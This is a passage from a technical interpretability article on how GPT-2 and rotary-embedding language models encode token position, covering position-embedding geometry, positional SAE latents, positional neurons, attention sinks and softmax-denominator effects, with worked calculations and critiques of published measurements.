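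Both the training texts and model size seem to matter. In versions of GPT-2 trained only on neuroscience articles, similarity declined weakly over about 450 tokens and did not oscillate strongly. Luo and Love say that the purpose of the oscillations is unclear and that they may be training artefacts.

The training objective also affects how accurately the index can be predicted from position vectors. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, fitted a linear regression to make this prediction, using the first 512 vectors of each model, and tested it on held-out vectors. The mean absolute error was 1.03 tokens for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT, while a constant guess would be off by 128 on average. RoBERTa and BERT are encoders that fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, and Wang and Chen suggest that such models may only need information about which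 words are nearby. BERT's vectors also change abruptly at index 128, because its training began with texts of 128 tokens and later moved to 512.

The regression on GPT-2 works even though the position vectors lie on a helix, because a helix advances along its axis as it winds. One direction can therefore track the index, and the regression can correct the remaining error with the other coordinates. Probing the residual stream is harder because it also contains the token vector and everything later layers have added.

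### Searching 24,576 latents

In the summer of 2024, two participants in a research training programme under Nanda spent a few days looking for positional features in an existing SAE for GPT-2 Small. The SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 for each dimension of the residual stream, and reconstructs the stream at the input of layer 0. Its training texts were 128 tokens long, so its training covered only the first 128 position vectors.

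An exhaustive test is possible at this layer because the activation is only $e_t + p_n$. With 50,257 tokens and 128 indices, there are 6,432,896 possible activations, and the two researchers could run all of them through the SAE instead of sampling text. This would be infeasible at any later layer, where the activation also depends on the tokens that came before.

They expected each latent's activation strength to split into a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the index,

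$$f_i(t, n) = g_i(t) + h_i(n)$$

with one of the two parts zero for every latent. To test this, they held the token fixed and varied the index, and then did the reverse.

The encoder is linear up to its last step, so before the ReLU every latent's input splits into a token part and a position part, plus a constant. The input is $m_i \cdot e_t + m_i \cdot p_n + b_i$, where $m_i$ is the latent's row in the encoder and $b_i$ its constant. The ReLU then breaks the split for any latent that responds to both parts. Suppose the token part is 0 or 2, the position part is 0 or 2, and the constant is −1. The latent has strength 0 when both parts are 0, strength 1 when one of them is 2, and strength 3 when both are. An additive latent would have strength 2 in the last case. If the constant is −3, the latent fires only when both parts are 2, so it detects certain tokens at certain positions.

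Such mixed latents are rare in this SAE, where the two researchers found almost entirely separate sets of latents for tokens and positions. This is roughly what one should expect at the input, where the token and position vectors are nearly orthogonal and are added together. The researchers didn't expect the separation to hold in later layers, where attention mixes content with position.

To pick out the positional latents, they gave each latent a position score:

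$$s_i = \max_{n}\; \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t} f_i(t, n)$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is the highest of 128 numbers, one per index, each of which is the latent's average strength over all tokens at that index. A latent that fires with strength 8 on a single token gets a score of 8/50,257, or about 0.00016. A latent that fires with strength 0.5 on every token between indices 40 and 55 gets 0.5, over three thousand times as much. Averaging over indices instead of taking the highest value would lower the scores of latents that fire at only a few indices. For example, it would divide the score of a latent that fires only at index 3 by 128.

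The score has three weaknesses. First, it can be high for a latent that isn't positional. A latent that fires with strength 2 on a third of the vocabulary, at every index, gets 0.67. Its flat profile reveals the problem, as does the spread of its strength over tokens at a fixed index, which is large for this latent and close to zero for a positional one. Second, the score favours latents that fire strongly over those that track position just as reliably but weakly. Third, it gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, including tokens that almost never occur in real text. At later layers one would have to average over texts instead, with all the precautions that apply to position means.

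### About fifty bands

The scores fell steeply, and only about 50 latents, or 0.2% of the dictionary, appeared to be positional. Their activation strength depended little on the token, and nearly all of them fired only on a band of neighbouring indices within the 128 tokens. The first few indices each had one or more latents of their own, while later indices shared latents. Latents for early positions also fired more strongly. Every index had at least one active positional latent.

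Before the ReLU, the activations of these latents varied almost sinusoidally with token position. Each curve rose above zero only once in 128 tokens, and the ReLU kept only that part, the band.

This happens because neighbouring position vectors are very similar, so an encoder row that has a large dot product with $p_{48}$ also has a large one with $p_{47}$ and $p_{49}$. The dot product falls as we move along the curve away from $p_{48}$, and where the curve winds, it falls like a cosine. The constant $b_i$ is negative and shifts the whole wave down, so only the values near its crest are still positive after the ReLU.

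A circle makes this exact. Let 128 positions make one full turn, so that each step is 360°/128 = 2.8125°, and let all vectors have length 1. Take a latent whose direction also has length 1 and points halfway between indices 7 and 8. Its dot product with a position vector is the cosine of the angle $\Delta$ between them. With a threshold of cos 22.5° the latent's strength is

$$f = \text{ReLU}(\cos\Delta - \cos 22.5^\circ)$$

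The latent is active wherever $\Delta$ is below 22.5°, or eight steps. Indices 0 to 15 are at most seven and a half steps away, so it fires on exactly these 16 positions. A second latent, pointing halfway between indices 23 and 24, fires on 16 to 31. Eight such latents, 45° apart, cover all 128 positions, and each position activates exactly one of them.

How good is the copy that these latents produce? A latent has one direction, so it reconstructs all 16 vectors of its band as multiples of the same vector. Even with the best possible strength, the squared error at angle $\Delta$ is $\sin^2\Delta$, which is near 0 in the middle of the band and 0.13 at its ends. Averaged over the circle, the error depends on the number of latents as follows:

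| Latents on the circle | Positions per latent | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 18% |
| 8 | 16 | 5% |
| 16 | 8 | 1.3% |
| 128 | 1 | 0% |

Only one latent is active at a time in every row, so adding latents improves the reconstruction without reducing sparsity. Real latents reconstruct somewhat less accurately than in the table, because a ReLU latent's activation weakens towards the ends of its band. In the example, its activation at index 0 or 15 is only about an eighth of that at 7 or 8. Overlapping neighbouring bands helps, because two weak activations can then add up.

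A different solution reproduces the circle perfectly with only four latents, which point right, left, up and down. Every point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of them. But the sparsity penalty depends on the sum of the strengths, which for this solution is $|\cos| + |\sin|$, or 1.27 on average. For a tiling of bands the sum is just under 1, so the penalty favours the bands even though four latents suffice.

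In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent fired on its own arc. The loss fell slowly as they added latents, and levelled off only once there were dozens of them.

They also found that the tiling stopped when the points varied in length as well as direction. With lengths between 0.5 and 2, their SAEs gained almost nothing from more than about two latents per dimension, which is the four-latent solution for a circle. Bands fail there because of the threshold. With the threshold from the example, a vector of length 0.5 never activates any latent, since its dot product can't exceed 0.5. A vector of length 2 activates a latent up to 62° away, which widens the band from 16 positions to 44.

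In GPT-2's input, each index has one vector of fixed length. The lengths change over the first hundred indices, which are most of what this SAE received, but each latent's threshold only has to suit the vectors in its own band. One would therefore expect the latents to tile the indices. There is less reason to expect this deeper in the network, where the strength of the positional part could vary with the text.

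An SAE doesn't end up with one latent per position, although the table above makes it look as though it should. The two researchers explain that neighbouring position vectors are so alike that the sparsity penalty discourages separate latents for them. The circle suggests a further reason. To fire on only one position, a latent must distinguish a cosine of 1 from its neighbours' cosine of 0.9988, and even a slight response to the token would blur a gap that small. This is not a problem for the first few positions, where GPT-2's vectors are much more spread out. If neighbours were 45° apart, the latent from the example would cover a single position.

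Latents are also in limited supply. Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of distributing latents among features, where each latent goes wherever it lowers the loss most. In one of their simulations, the most common feature was a curve, and tiling it more finely always lowered the loss. An SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. The GPT-2 dictionary used only about 50 latents on position, even though every token has a position, which makes this kind of waste likely. One limit on the waste is that texts of 128 tokens contain only 128 different position vectors, so having more than one latent for each would gain nothing.

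The two researchers expected the number of positional latents to grow predictably with dictionary size. They suggested position as a test case for feature splitting, in which a wider SAE divides one latent's range among several narrower ones, but they did not train SAEs of other sizes to check their prediction. Their result comes from one SAE at one layer, and that SAE reconstructs GPT-2's activations badly outside its 128-token context.

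### What a list of bands leaves out

The two researchers objected to their own result. Each positional latent has a short, accurate description, such as "fires on indices 40 to 55", but someone who read all fifty descriptions would still not know that the position vectors lie on a helix. The shape depends on how the latents' directions are arranged, and printing out the decoder matrix doesn't explain it.

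The circle is an example of this loss. Its eight latents have the descriptions "0 to 15", "16 to 31" and so on up to "112 to 127". The list would be the same if the 128 vectors lay along a gentle arc or formed eight unrelated clusters, so it doesn't show that the last band lies right beside the first on the circle.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is general. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the paper finds curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours. An SAE can represent such a curve by tiling it or by using a small fixed group of latents that spans the space containing the curve. In the second case, the latents' strengths vary smoothly along the curve, as with the four latents that point along the axes of the circle. In experiments on artificial data with known curves, the number of latents active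 per input determined the outcome. The compact solution appeared near four. With fewer, the SAE broke the curves up among unrelated latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired together and lost their specificity. SAEs on real models mostly produced a mixture of tiling and compact groups, so the shape rarely showed in any single latent.

This supports the objection but narrows it to the practice of interpreting one latent at a time. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs its input well must have preserved the geometry somewhere in its activations. In GPT-2, once the position score has identified the positional latents, there is a fairly simple way to look for that geometry. At each index, we can sum the latents' directions, weighted by their average activations. This gives a curve of 128 points, whose principal components we can compare with those of the true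 position vectors. If the two match, the fifty bands together describe the first part of the helix.

One can find the group without a score by looking at how the latents fire jointly. Latents that tile one curve fire on different tokens, since a token at index 45 is not also at index 100, while the latents of a compact group fire together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model of these pairwise attractions and repulsions to the on/off patterns of all latents in their artificial data. The resulting groups matched the true curves, and decoding through each group recovered the curve's shape. They warn that on real models, latents that respond to several things at once make the method unreliable.

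The missing geometry also makes a token's apparent position hard to change. Turning up the latent for index 60 can't move a token there from index 20, because the latent for the band around 20 would still be active and the sum of the two would lie off the curve of real position vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as one reason why steering a model through single latents often works poorly.

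### Positional neurons

The search for positional latents began as an attempt to repeat an earlier finding about neurons. A feed-forward block multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The entries between the two matrix multiplications are the block's neurons, and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers. Neurons are part of the model itself, unlike an SAE's latents, so a neuron that tracks position is more direct evidence that the model computes something from position.

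Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT has learned position embeddings, and its neurons use ReLU. Voita and colleagues ran texts of $T = 2{,}048$ tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code through the models. For every neuron they recorded the share $r_n$ of texts in which it was active at index $n$, and its overall rate $r$. They then computed the mutual information between activity and position, which measures how much the index tells one about whether the neuron is active:

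$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\left[r_n \log\frac{r_n}{r} + (1-r_n)\log\frac{1-r_n}{1-r}\right]$$

A neuron that is active at the same rate at every index scores 0. One that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores the maximum, 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if the value exceeded 0.05. This threshold admits neurons that depend on position only in part. A neuron that fires on 70% of tokens in the first half and 30% in the second gets 0.08, although within either half the content decides whether it fires. The threshold also excludes some clearly positional neurons, including the kind that prompted the search. Voita and colleagues started looking for positional neurons because they had noticed some that fire only at the first few positions, but a neuron that fires on exactly the first five of 2,048 tokens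 gets 0.017. The position score ranks narrow latents as high as wide ones, so using both measures would be sensible.

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons by their activity profiles, which show how closely each neuron follows position. The most striking neurons oscillate. They are active on one range of indices, inactive on the next, active again on a third, and so on, with the same pattern for encyclopedia articles and code. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strongly oscillating neurons. Their active ranges have nearly the same pattern, each shifted a little from the last, and it takes all ten to cover every position. An oscillating neuron's activity doesn't distinguish one cycle from another, but other neurons in the model switch on or off once, at a certain index, and the combination determines the position rather accurately.

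This tiling resembles the one the SAE found in GPT-2, but here the model itself formed it. It is unlikely to be a simple copy of periodic position vectors, because Luo and Love found no periodic pattern in the position vectors of this 125-million-parameter model. A weak periodic component might not show up in their similarity plots, though.

Positional neurons also vary with model size. In OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, oscillating neurons were the most common positional type, but the larger models had none. Positional neurons in the larger models have broader, vaguer profiles, which Voita and colleagues take as a sign that these models depend less on absolute position. This is a guess about what the models use, based only on neuron activity. A large model might instead spread precise position information over many neurons that each look vague.

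Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) provide the evidence for GPT-2 itself in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five models that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. For each neuron, they found the neuron in the other models whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the correlation that random mixtures of neurons reached, and called a neuron universal if the remainder exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, and in GPT-2 Small 4.16% did.

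Some of these universal neurons are positional. Gurnee and colleagues found them with the same mutual information measure, mostly in the first three layers, and they plot twenty from GPT-2 Small whose activations vary with position in different ways. Because such neurons recur in separately trained models, they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Nobody has done a comparable check on the fifty positional latents.

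It is odd that GPT-2 has these neurons, because training could have put any function of the index directly into the position table. As Gurnee and colleagues remark, a neuron seems a noisier way to supply it. These neurons are also a small minority. In GPT-2 Small, the input weights of the first feed-forward block overlap strongly with the main token directions and hardly at all with the main position directions.

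Models can also develop positional neurons without position embeddings. Voita and colleagues trained two 125-million-parameter models on the same 3 billion tokens, one with position embeddings and one without. Haviv and colleagues had already shown that a probe can recover position from a model without them, and Voita and colleagues suspected that such a model encodes position with neurons. Their model without embeddings did develop many strongly positional neurons, mostly ones that switch on or off past a certain index. It had no oscillating neurons. These may be harder to learn, since in the model with embeddings they were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 training batches and appeared only by 300,000.

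## Tracing how a rotary model comes to hold absolute position

Putting 500 extra tokens in front of a text changes what causal attention computes in a rotary model, because every original token then has 500 more predecessors to attend to. This happens even though no absolute index enters the computation. Adding 500 to every index only renumbers the tokens and doesn't change the model's output. The argument that a rotary model has no access to absolute position started from that correct observation about renumbering, but the observation doesn't cover adding tokens.

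Absolute position can enter the residual stream of a rotary model in two ways. First, the attention softmax divides by a sum over all the tokens that the current token can attend to, and at index $i$ this sum has $i+1$ terms. Second, the token at index 0 can attend only to itself, so its activation develops differently from all the others, and later tokens can attend to it.

### The softmax denominator

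Suppose a head's scores depend only on distance, as they would under RoPE if all tokens were identical. Write $f(d)$ for the score at distance $d$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is then

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}$$

The numerator depends only on the distance, but $Z_i$ gains a term with every token, so the weight depends on the index too.

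If all scores are equal, $Z_i = i+1$ and every token gets the weight $1/(i+1)$. The head then writes the first token's value into the stream with weight 1 at index 0, 0.5 at index 1 and 0.1 at index 9. If instead $e^{f(d)}$ halves with each step back, so that the score falls by about 0.69 per token, the denominator $Z_i$ is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The weight a token gives to itself is therefore 1, 0.67, 0.57, 0.53 and so on, approaching 0.5, and it hardly changes after about ten tokens.

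How far into the text the denominator reveals the index depends on how quickly the scores fall with distance. This table adds a third head, in which $e^{f(d)}$ falls by only 1% per token:

| Weight a token gives itself | Index 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 99 | 499 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0020 |
| 1% decline per token | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.0101 |
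| Halving per token | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.5005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### From attention weights to the residual stream

A probe reads the residual stream, so the attention weights' dependence on the index has to carry over to the head's output, which doesn't happen automatically. Suppose the values have the same average $u$ at every index, and the weights don't depend on the content. The average output at index $i$ is then $\sum_j a_{i,j}\,u$, which equals $u$ because the weights sum to one. Dong and colleagues make this point for a head with equal scores, whose mean output is the same at every index even though its weights differ.

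A BOS token changes this, because it puts the same unusual value $v_0$ at the start of every text. The average output becomes

$$u + a_{i,0}\,(v_0 - u)$$

so the position means lie on a straight line between $v_0$ and $u$. A linear probe along that line reads off the weight on the first token, which is $1/(i+1)$ in the head with equal scores.

Without a BOS token, a head's preference for certain content has a similar effect. Suppose half of all tokens have the value +1 and half have −1, and the head gives each +1 token three times the weight of a −1 token. At index 0 the head can attend to only one token, so its average output over texts is 0. At index 1, two equal tokens give +1 or −1, and a mixed pair gives $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$, so the average is 0.25. It rises to 0.34 at index 2 and 0.39 at index 3, and by index 99 it is within 0.004 of its limit of 0.5. Dong and colleagues built such a head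 with and without RoPE and ran it on 10,000 random sequences of 2,048 tokens. In both versions the average output rose quickly over the first tokens and then levelled off. This fits their finding that only about the first four tokens have clearly distinct means after layer 1.

### Spread instead of average

Position can also affect the variance of activations without changing their mean. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* derives this for the untrained network it probes, which has GPT-2 Small's dimensions and no position encoding. The network's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and its inputs are independent random vectors. With weights this small, all the attention scores are close to zero, so each head attends almost evenly to every token it can reach. The output at the $m$-th token is thus an average of $m$ independent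 vectors, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/m$.

The normalisation step before the next block rescales every vector to the same spread, but it doesn't change the mixture of token input and attention output inside the vector, which still varies with position. With these settings, the token's own input makes up about 0.4% of the variance after the first attention block at the first token, 30% at the hundredth and 68% at the 512th. The fixed random weights also amplify some coordinates of the attention output more than others, so the relative spread of the coordinates changes with position.

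On sequences of 512 vectors, the paper's probe was off by roughly 40 to 100 tokens on average, depending on the number of layers, against 128 for a constant guess. The probe was a two-layer network with a ReLU between the layers. It needed the ReLU because a linear probe on the first attention block's output could do no better than a constant guess. Flipping the sign of every input vector flips that output too, so positive and negative activations are equally common at each index and their mean is zero. However, a feed-forward block can turn the difference in spread between indices into a difference in averages. If a coordinate is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, its average after a ReLU is about $0.4s$.

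The argument also applies to an untrained rotary model, because rotating random queries and keys leaves their scores just as small. It is less clear how much of the argument holds after training. In a trained model without position embeddings, the spread in the lowest layer still declined with the index much as predicted, but the higher layers deviated. The $1/m$ curve also flattens as $m$ grows, which fits the larger probe errors that Haviv and colleagues found late in the sequence. An encoder lacks this signal because every token averages over the whole text.

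### Overlap between neighbouring tokens

Averaging over predecessors also gives neighbouring tokens similar vectors. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy observed in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) that nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones, in both trained and randomly initialised models. They propose that a model could reconstruct positions from these similarities.

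The simplest case is a head with equal scores and independent input vectors of equal length. The average over the first 90 tokens and the average over the first 100 have 90 tokens in common, and their cosine similarity is $\sqrt{90/100} = 0.95$. For the first 10 and the first 20 tokens it is 0.71, and for the first 490 and the first 500 it is 0.99. The similarity between positions ten tokens apart therefore depends on where they are in the text, so it carries information about absolute position as well as distance. Neighbouring positions also become harder to tell apart further into the text.

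In *Behind RoPE*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that such overlaps make attention scores depend on position from the second layer on. Their model has no trained weights, no feed-forward blocks and no position encoding. Each layer normalises the stream vectors, uses their dot products as scores, and adds the weighted average to the stream. The inputs are random vectors of length 1. After one layer, a query's stream vector has the same dot product with that of every earlier token. But early tokens have longer vectors, so normalisation in the next layer shrinks them more. The first token attends only to itself, which doubles its vector, while the vector at index 99 has a length of about 1.03.

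For a query at index 99, independent inputs give these scores in the second layer:

| Index of the key | 0 | 9 | 49 | 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0095 | 0.0152 | 0.0180 | 0.0185 |

The scores are higher for tokens closer to the query, much as they are under common position encodings, but they don't depend only on distance. The score for the token just before the query is 0.0185 when the query is at index 99 and 0.106 when it is at index 9.

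These differences are tiny, and a score difference of 0.009 changes an attention weight by less than 1%. But they grew over the next layers when Kim and colleagues simulated the network. The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without position encoding on 20 billion tokens. Its second layer showed the same pattern much more strongly, so the trained weights must amplify it. Contrary to the theory, the first feed-forward block seemed to reverse the pattern, and the next normalisation restored it. Kim and colleagues couldn't explain why.

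Kim and colleagues then looked for the effect in three rotary models, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. They averaged the attention scores over all heads and 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, then subtracted the mean score for each distance, which would leave nothing if only distance mattered. They found no such pattern in the first layer, as expected, because the stream there holds only token embeddings. In the later layers, deviations of up to about 1 remained, compared with typical scores of up to about 10, and the first few keys stood out most. Because they measured scores before the softmax, the same layer's softmax denominator can't explain the deviations, so the position information must already have been in the stream. They didn't test whether the deviations affect the models' predictions.

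A model can rely on this kind of information even when it has a position table, as GPT-2 Small does. Its strongest previous-token head, in the fifth layer, gives the preceding token about a hundred times as much attention, on average, as the token at the next most favoured distance. The head can do this without a distinct position vector for each token. When the rows of the position table are averaged in groups of ten, so that ten consecutive tokens get the same vector, the head's attention pattern and the model's predictions stay almost identical. When the prompt asks for two words to be repeated in order, the model still gives the right word a probability above 99%. Performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

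In a second experiment, the position table stays intact, but every fifth token can't attend to its predecessor in the first four layers. This clearly disrupts the head's pattern, so the pattern depends on information that earlier attention blocks add to the residual stream. But blocking attention also keeps those tokens from receiving their predecessors' content, so the experiment doesn't isolate positional information.

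Feeding GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times shows how the position component changes across layers, since subtracting the average vector at a given layer leaves mostly position. By the third layer the component still forms a helix in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the original position table, but the helix itself has changed. Averaging this later component over groups of ten positions badly disrupts the previous-token heads of the third and fourth layers. The attention scores of these heads rise towards later tokens and drop at the current one, so the previous token scores highest once the causal mask removes all future tokens. Attending to the previous token depends on relative position, but early layers compute the component these heads use with the help of the mask, as a rotary model must do for absolute position.

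### The first token's separate path

The token at index 0 attends only to itself, so its stream vector after each layer depends only on its vector after the previous layer. When that token is BOS, the vector after each layer is the same in every text. Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B the vector's length grows from about 1 at the input to 20 after the first layer and 594 by layer 5, about 14 times the length of a typical vector in the middle of a text. Normalisation before attention keeps the heads from using this length directly, but they can use the vector's direction.

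Many heads attend very strongly to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which is called an attention sink. Ruscio and colleagues tested whether this depends on the token itself or on its position. When they moved BOS to index 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, one head gave it 92% of its attention on average. When they put a random uncommon token at index 0 instead, no head gave it more than 5%. In Qwen-2.5-3B, which has no BOS token, whatever token comes first becomes the sink.

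A model can recognise the first token without a special marker. One possible signal is that the first token's attention output consists entirely of its own value, while later tokens get a mixture. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the attention sink to a part of the network spanning two blocks, and argue that the sink follows from causal attention alone, whatever the token means. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes a related training experiment in which a fixed token at a set index near the start replaced the first token as the sink. When the fixed token was about 16 or more tokens in, the first token became the sink again.

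Sinks let later tokens receive information from the start of the text. Dong and colleagues tested whether position information reaches them this way. They removed from attention either the first four tokens' entire values or only the positional component. They then measured how much the position means beyond token 256 changed, using the cosine similarity between the old and new means.

| Model | Similarity, values deleted | Perplexity | Similarity, positional component removed | Perplexity |
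|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary TinyLlama | 0.84 | 6.1 → 12.0 | 0.17 | over 1,000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 6.7 → 16.3 | 0.21 | over 1,000 |
| Yi-9B | 0.98 | 7.1 → 8.0 | 0.54 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.98 | 8.0 → 9.5 | 0.74 | 217 |

Removing part of the value does far more damage than removing all of it, probably because partial removal leaves the first token with an average-looking value, and heads that give this token most of their attention then write a large amount of that value into every later token. According to *Attention Needs to Focus*, a sink's value normally varies much less than other tokens' values. The perplexities above 1,000 therefore probably reflect the addition of a large, unfamiliar vector to the stream as well as the loss of position information.

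Deleting the values is a fairer test, and its results are mixed. In TinyLlama, deleting those of the first four tokens had a far larger effect than deleting those of the next 250 or so, which left the cosine similarity at 0.99 and perplexity at 6.4. In Yi and Qwen, deleting values had little effect on the later means. But the similarity might understate the effect because it compares whole means, which include a large part that is the same at every index. The positional component could therefore change a lot while the similarity stays high.

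### How much comes from each source

Ruscio and colleagues tried to divide the effect between the denominator and the residual stream. They measured how much $R^2$ rises when the two indices are added to a prediction based on distance alone, first in the normal model and then with the causal mask removed, so that every token attends to the whole text. Without the mask, all denominators have the same number of terms, so Ruscio and colleagues attribute to the mask whatever part of the rise disappears, and the rest to position information in the stream.

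The effect is concentrated at the start of the text. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average rise in $R^2$ was 0.296 for queries at indices 0 to 4, 0.080 for indices 5 to 11 and 0.032 for indices 12 to 24. After index 25 it was 0.016 or less. Removing the mask lowered the rise at indices 0 to 4 to 0.114 but left the others about the same. In Qwen, removing the mask more than halved the effect at every index.

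To find out what the remainder consists of, Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS embedding in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token, again with the mask removed. For queries at indices 0 to 4, the remaining effect fell by about 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. They conclude that the first token's fixed path accounts for a substantial part of the position information in the residual stream at early queries, but they do not explain the other 60%.

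This is the most direct attempt to separate the two sources, but it has serious problems. One is that it is unclear which quantity the regression predicts. Ruscio and colleagues define their measure on the attention scores, which are computed before the denominator is applied, so the denominator can't affect the scores of its own layer. The first layer's scores depend only on the token embeddings and the rotation. Removing the mask leaves them unchanged, so 100% of the effect should remain there. In Mistral, only about 50% remained at the first layer. In Llama, between 50% and 70% remained at every layer, and in Qwen between 15% and 30%. The regression may have used the attention weights or their logarithms, $f(i-j) - \log Z_i$, which do depend on the denominator. If it used the scores, the decline must have some other cause.

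The method also assumes that the two parts add up, which Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. Removing the mask equalises the denominators, but it also lets the first token attend to the rest of the text, which ends its separate path. The experiment therefore changes both sources at once, in a network that was never trained on unmasked text. As an indirect check, they compared switching off the rotation with scrambling its speeds. Both raised the measure, by similar factors in Llama (2.9 and 2.7) and Mistral (2.1 and 2.1) and less similar ones in Qwen (3.2 and 2.4). That comparison doesn't involve the mask, so it provides little evidence on whether the effects of mask and stream add up.

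Without a mask, the edge of the text could supply position. Rotary image models have no causal mask, and all their softmax sums have the same number of terms. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* found that probes on four such models correctly classified the row or column of patches at the edge of the image 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 14% to 56% in the centre. A patch at the border has neighbours on one side only, as does the first token of an unmasked text, so part of the remainder could be an edge effect that the normal model doesn't have.

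The reported shares also disagree with each other. The following figures all give the portion of the effect that remained without the mask:

| Model | All heads together | Queries at index 0–4 | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 51% | 66% |

The figure for all heads should be a weighted average of the figures for each layer, so it can't be lower than the lowest layer. But in Mistral the total is 12% while every layer is at 50% or more, and the totals for Llama and Qwen are also below their lowest layers. The analyses must differ in their data or their measure, and it is unclear which one to trust.

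The BOS result has a similar limitation. Swapping the embedding changes the first token's path, but it also tends to remove the sink, so fewer heads attend to the first token. When Ruscio and colleagues instead replaced the vector at index 0 at every layer with an average vector from the middle of the same text, the effect rose to 128% of its previous size. They attribute this to the variation between texts that the replacement introduces. The BOS result shows that the identity of the first token influences how strongly attention depends on the index, but it doesn't establish how much position information the first token supplies in a normal, masked model.

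### Position hundreds of tokens into a text

Both mechanisms are strongest at the start of the sequence, so they may not explain position information at index 500. A single head with equal attention scores gives the first token a weight of 0.0020 at index 499 and 0.0017 at index 599. The effects of content would easily hide a difference that small.

Depth helps, because later layers can read the first token through the tokens in between. Take a stack of heads with equal scores, ignoring the residual connection, so that every layer averages the vectors of the layer below. The first token's share of the result is:

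| | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index 99 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 14.3% |
| Index 499 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 4.8% |

Under RoPE, attention also tends to weaken with distance. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses a simplified rotary model with a two-dimensional stream and finds that, within one layer, the attention weight between positions $i$ and $j$ falls roughly as $e^{-c(i-j)^2\theta^2}$, where $\theta$ is the rotation speed and $c$ a constant. Over several layers, the growing influence of early tokens counteracts this decline.

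A strong preference for the first token helps even more. Suppose a head's score for the first token is higher than its scores for all the others by 6.2, so that the first token counts as much as 500 ordinary ones. Its weight at index $i$ is then

$$a_{i,0} = \frac{500}{500+i}$$

which is 0.83 at index 100, 0.50 at index 500 and 0.45 at index 600. This combines both mechanisms, since the head reads the first token and the denominator counts the rest. A difference of 6.2 is within the range of scores that Kim and colleagues measured. The scores also have to stay nearly constant over hundreds of tokens, which the slow rotations allow. In a head with 64 dimensions, the eight slowest of the 32 pairs turn by no more than half a radian over 500 tokens.

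The head's weight would give only an approximate index, because ordinary tokens don't all contribute equally to the denominator. If their contributions vary independently with a standard deviation as large as their mean, the sum over 500 tokens is off by about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$ tokens' worth. The weight would then indicate the index to within a few dozen tokens, even in the middle of a long text. Real contributions are correlated through topic, so the error would be larger, but the mechanisms could still carry position that far at a coarse resolution.

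The best evidence that position information spreads from the start of the sequence comes from models with windowed attention. Dong and colleagues trained versions of TinyLlama in which each token can attend only to the last 512 tokens. After the first layer, only the initial tokens had distinct position means. Each further layer added about 512 distinct means, as expected if the information travels one window per layer. Tokens beyond these all had the same mean.

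In models with full attention, the evidence is weaker. Ruscio and colleagues found that attention hardly depends on absolute position after index 25, but they averaged over all heads, so they could have missed a few specialised ones. Dong and colleagues found that the mean activations at different positions are evenly spread by layer 7, but they averaged over thousands of texts. The means at indices 1,500 and 1,510 could therefore be reliably different even if the activations of individual tokens at these indices overlap almost completely. A probe trained on single activations from long texts, with its error reported at each index, would measure how precisely a rotary model represents position that far into a text.

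## Finding features that count from the start of a text, paragraph, sentence or line

The exhaustive test that revealed GPT-2's bands isn't possible in a rotary model, because position appears in the residual stream only after attention has mixed in the content of earlier tokens. Finding positional latents in a trained rotary model requires running text through it and looking for latents whose activation varies with distance from the start of the text, paragraph, sentence or line.

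### Sampling text and labelling distances

The investigator runs a few thousand long texts through the model, saves the residual stream after a chosen layer and passes it through an SAE for that layer. The investigator also labels each token with its distance from the start of the input, the last paragraph break, the last full stop and the last line break, then compares every latent's activation with each of these distances.

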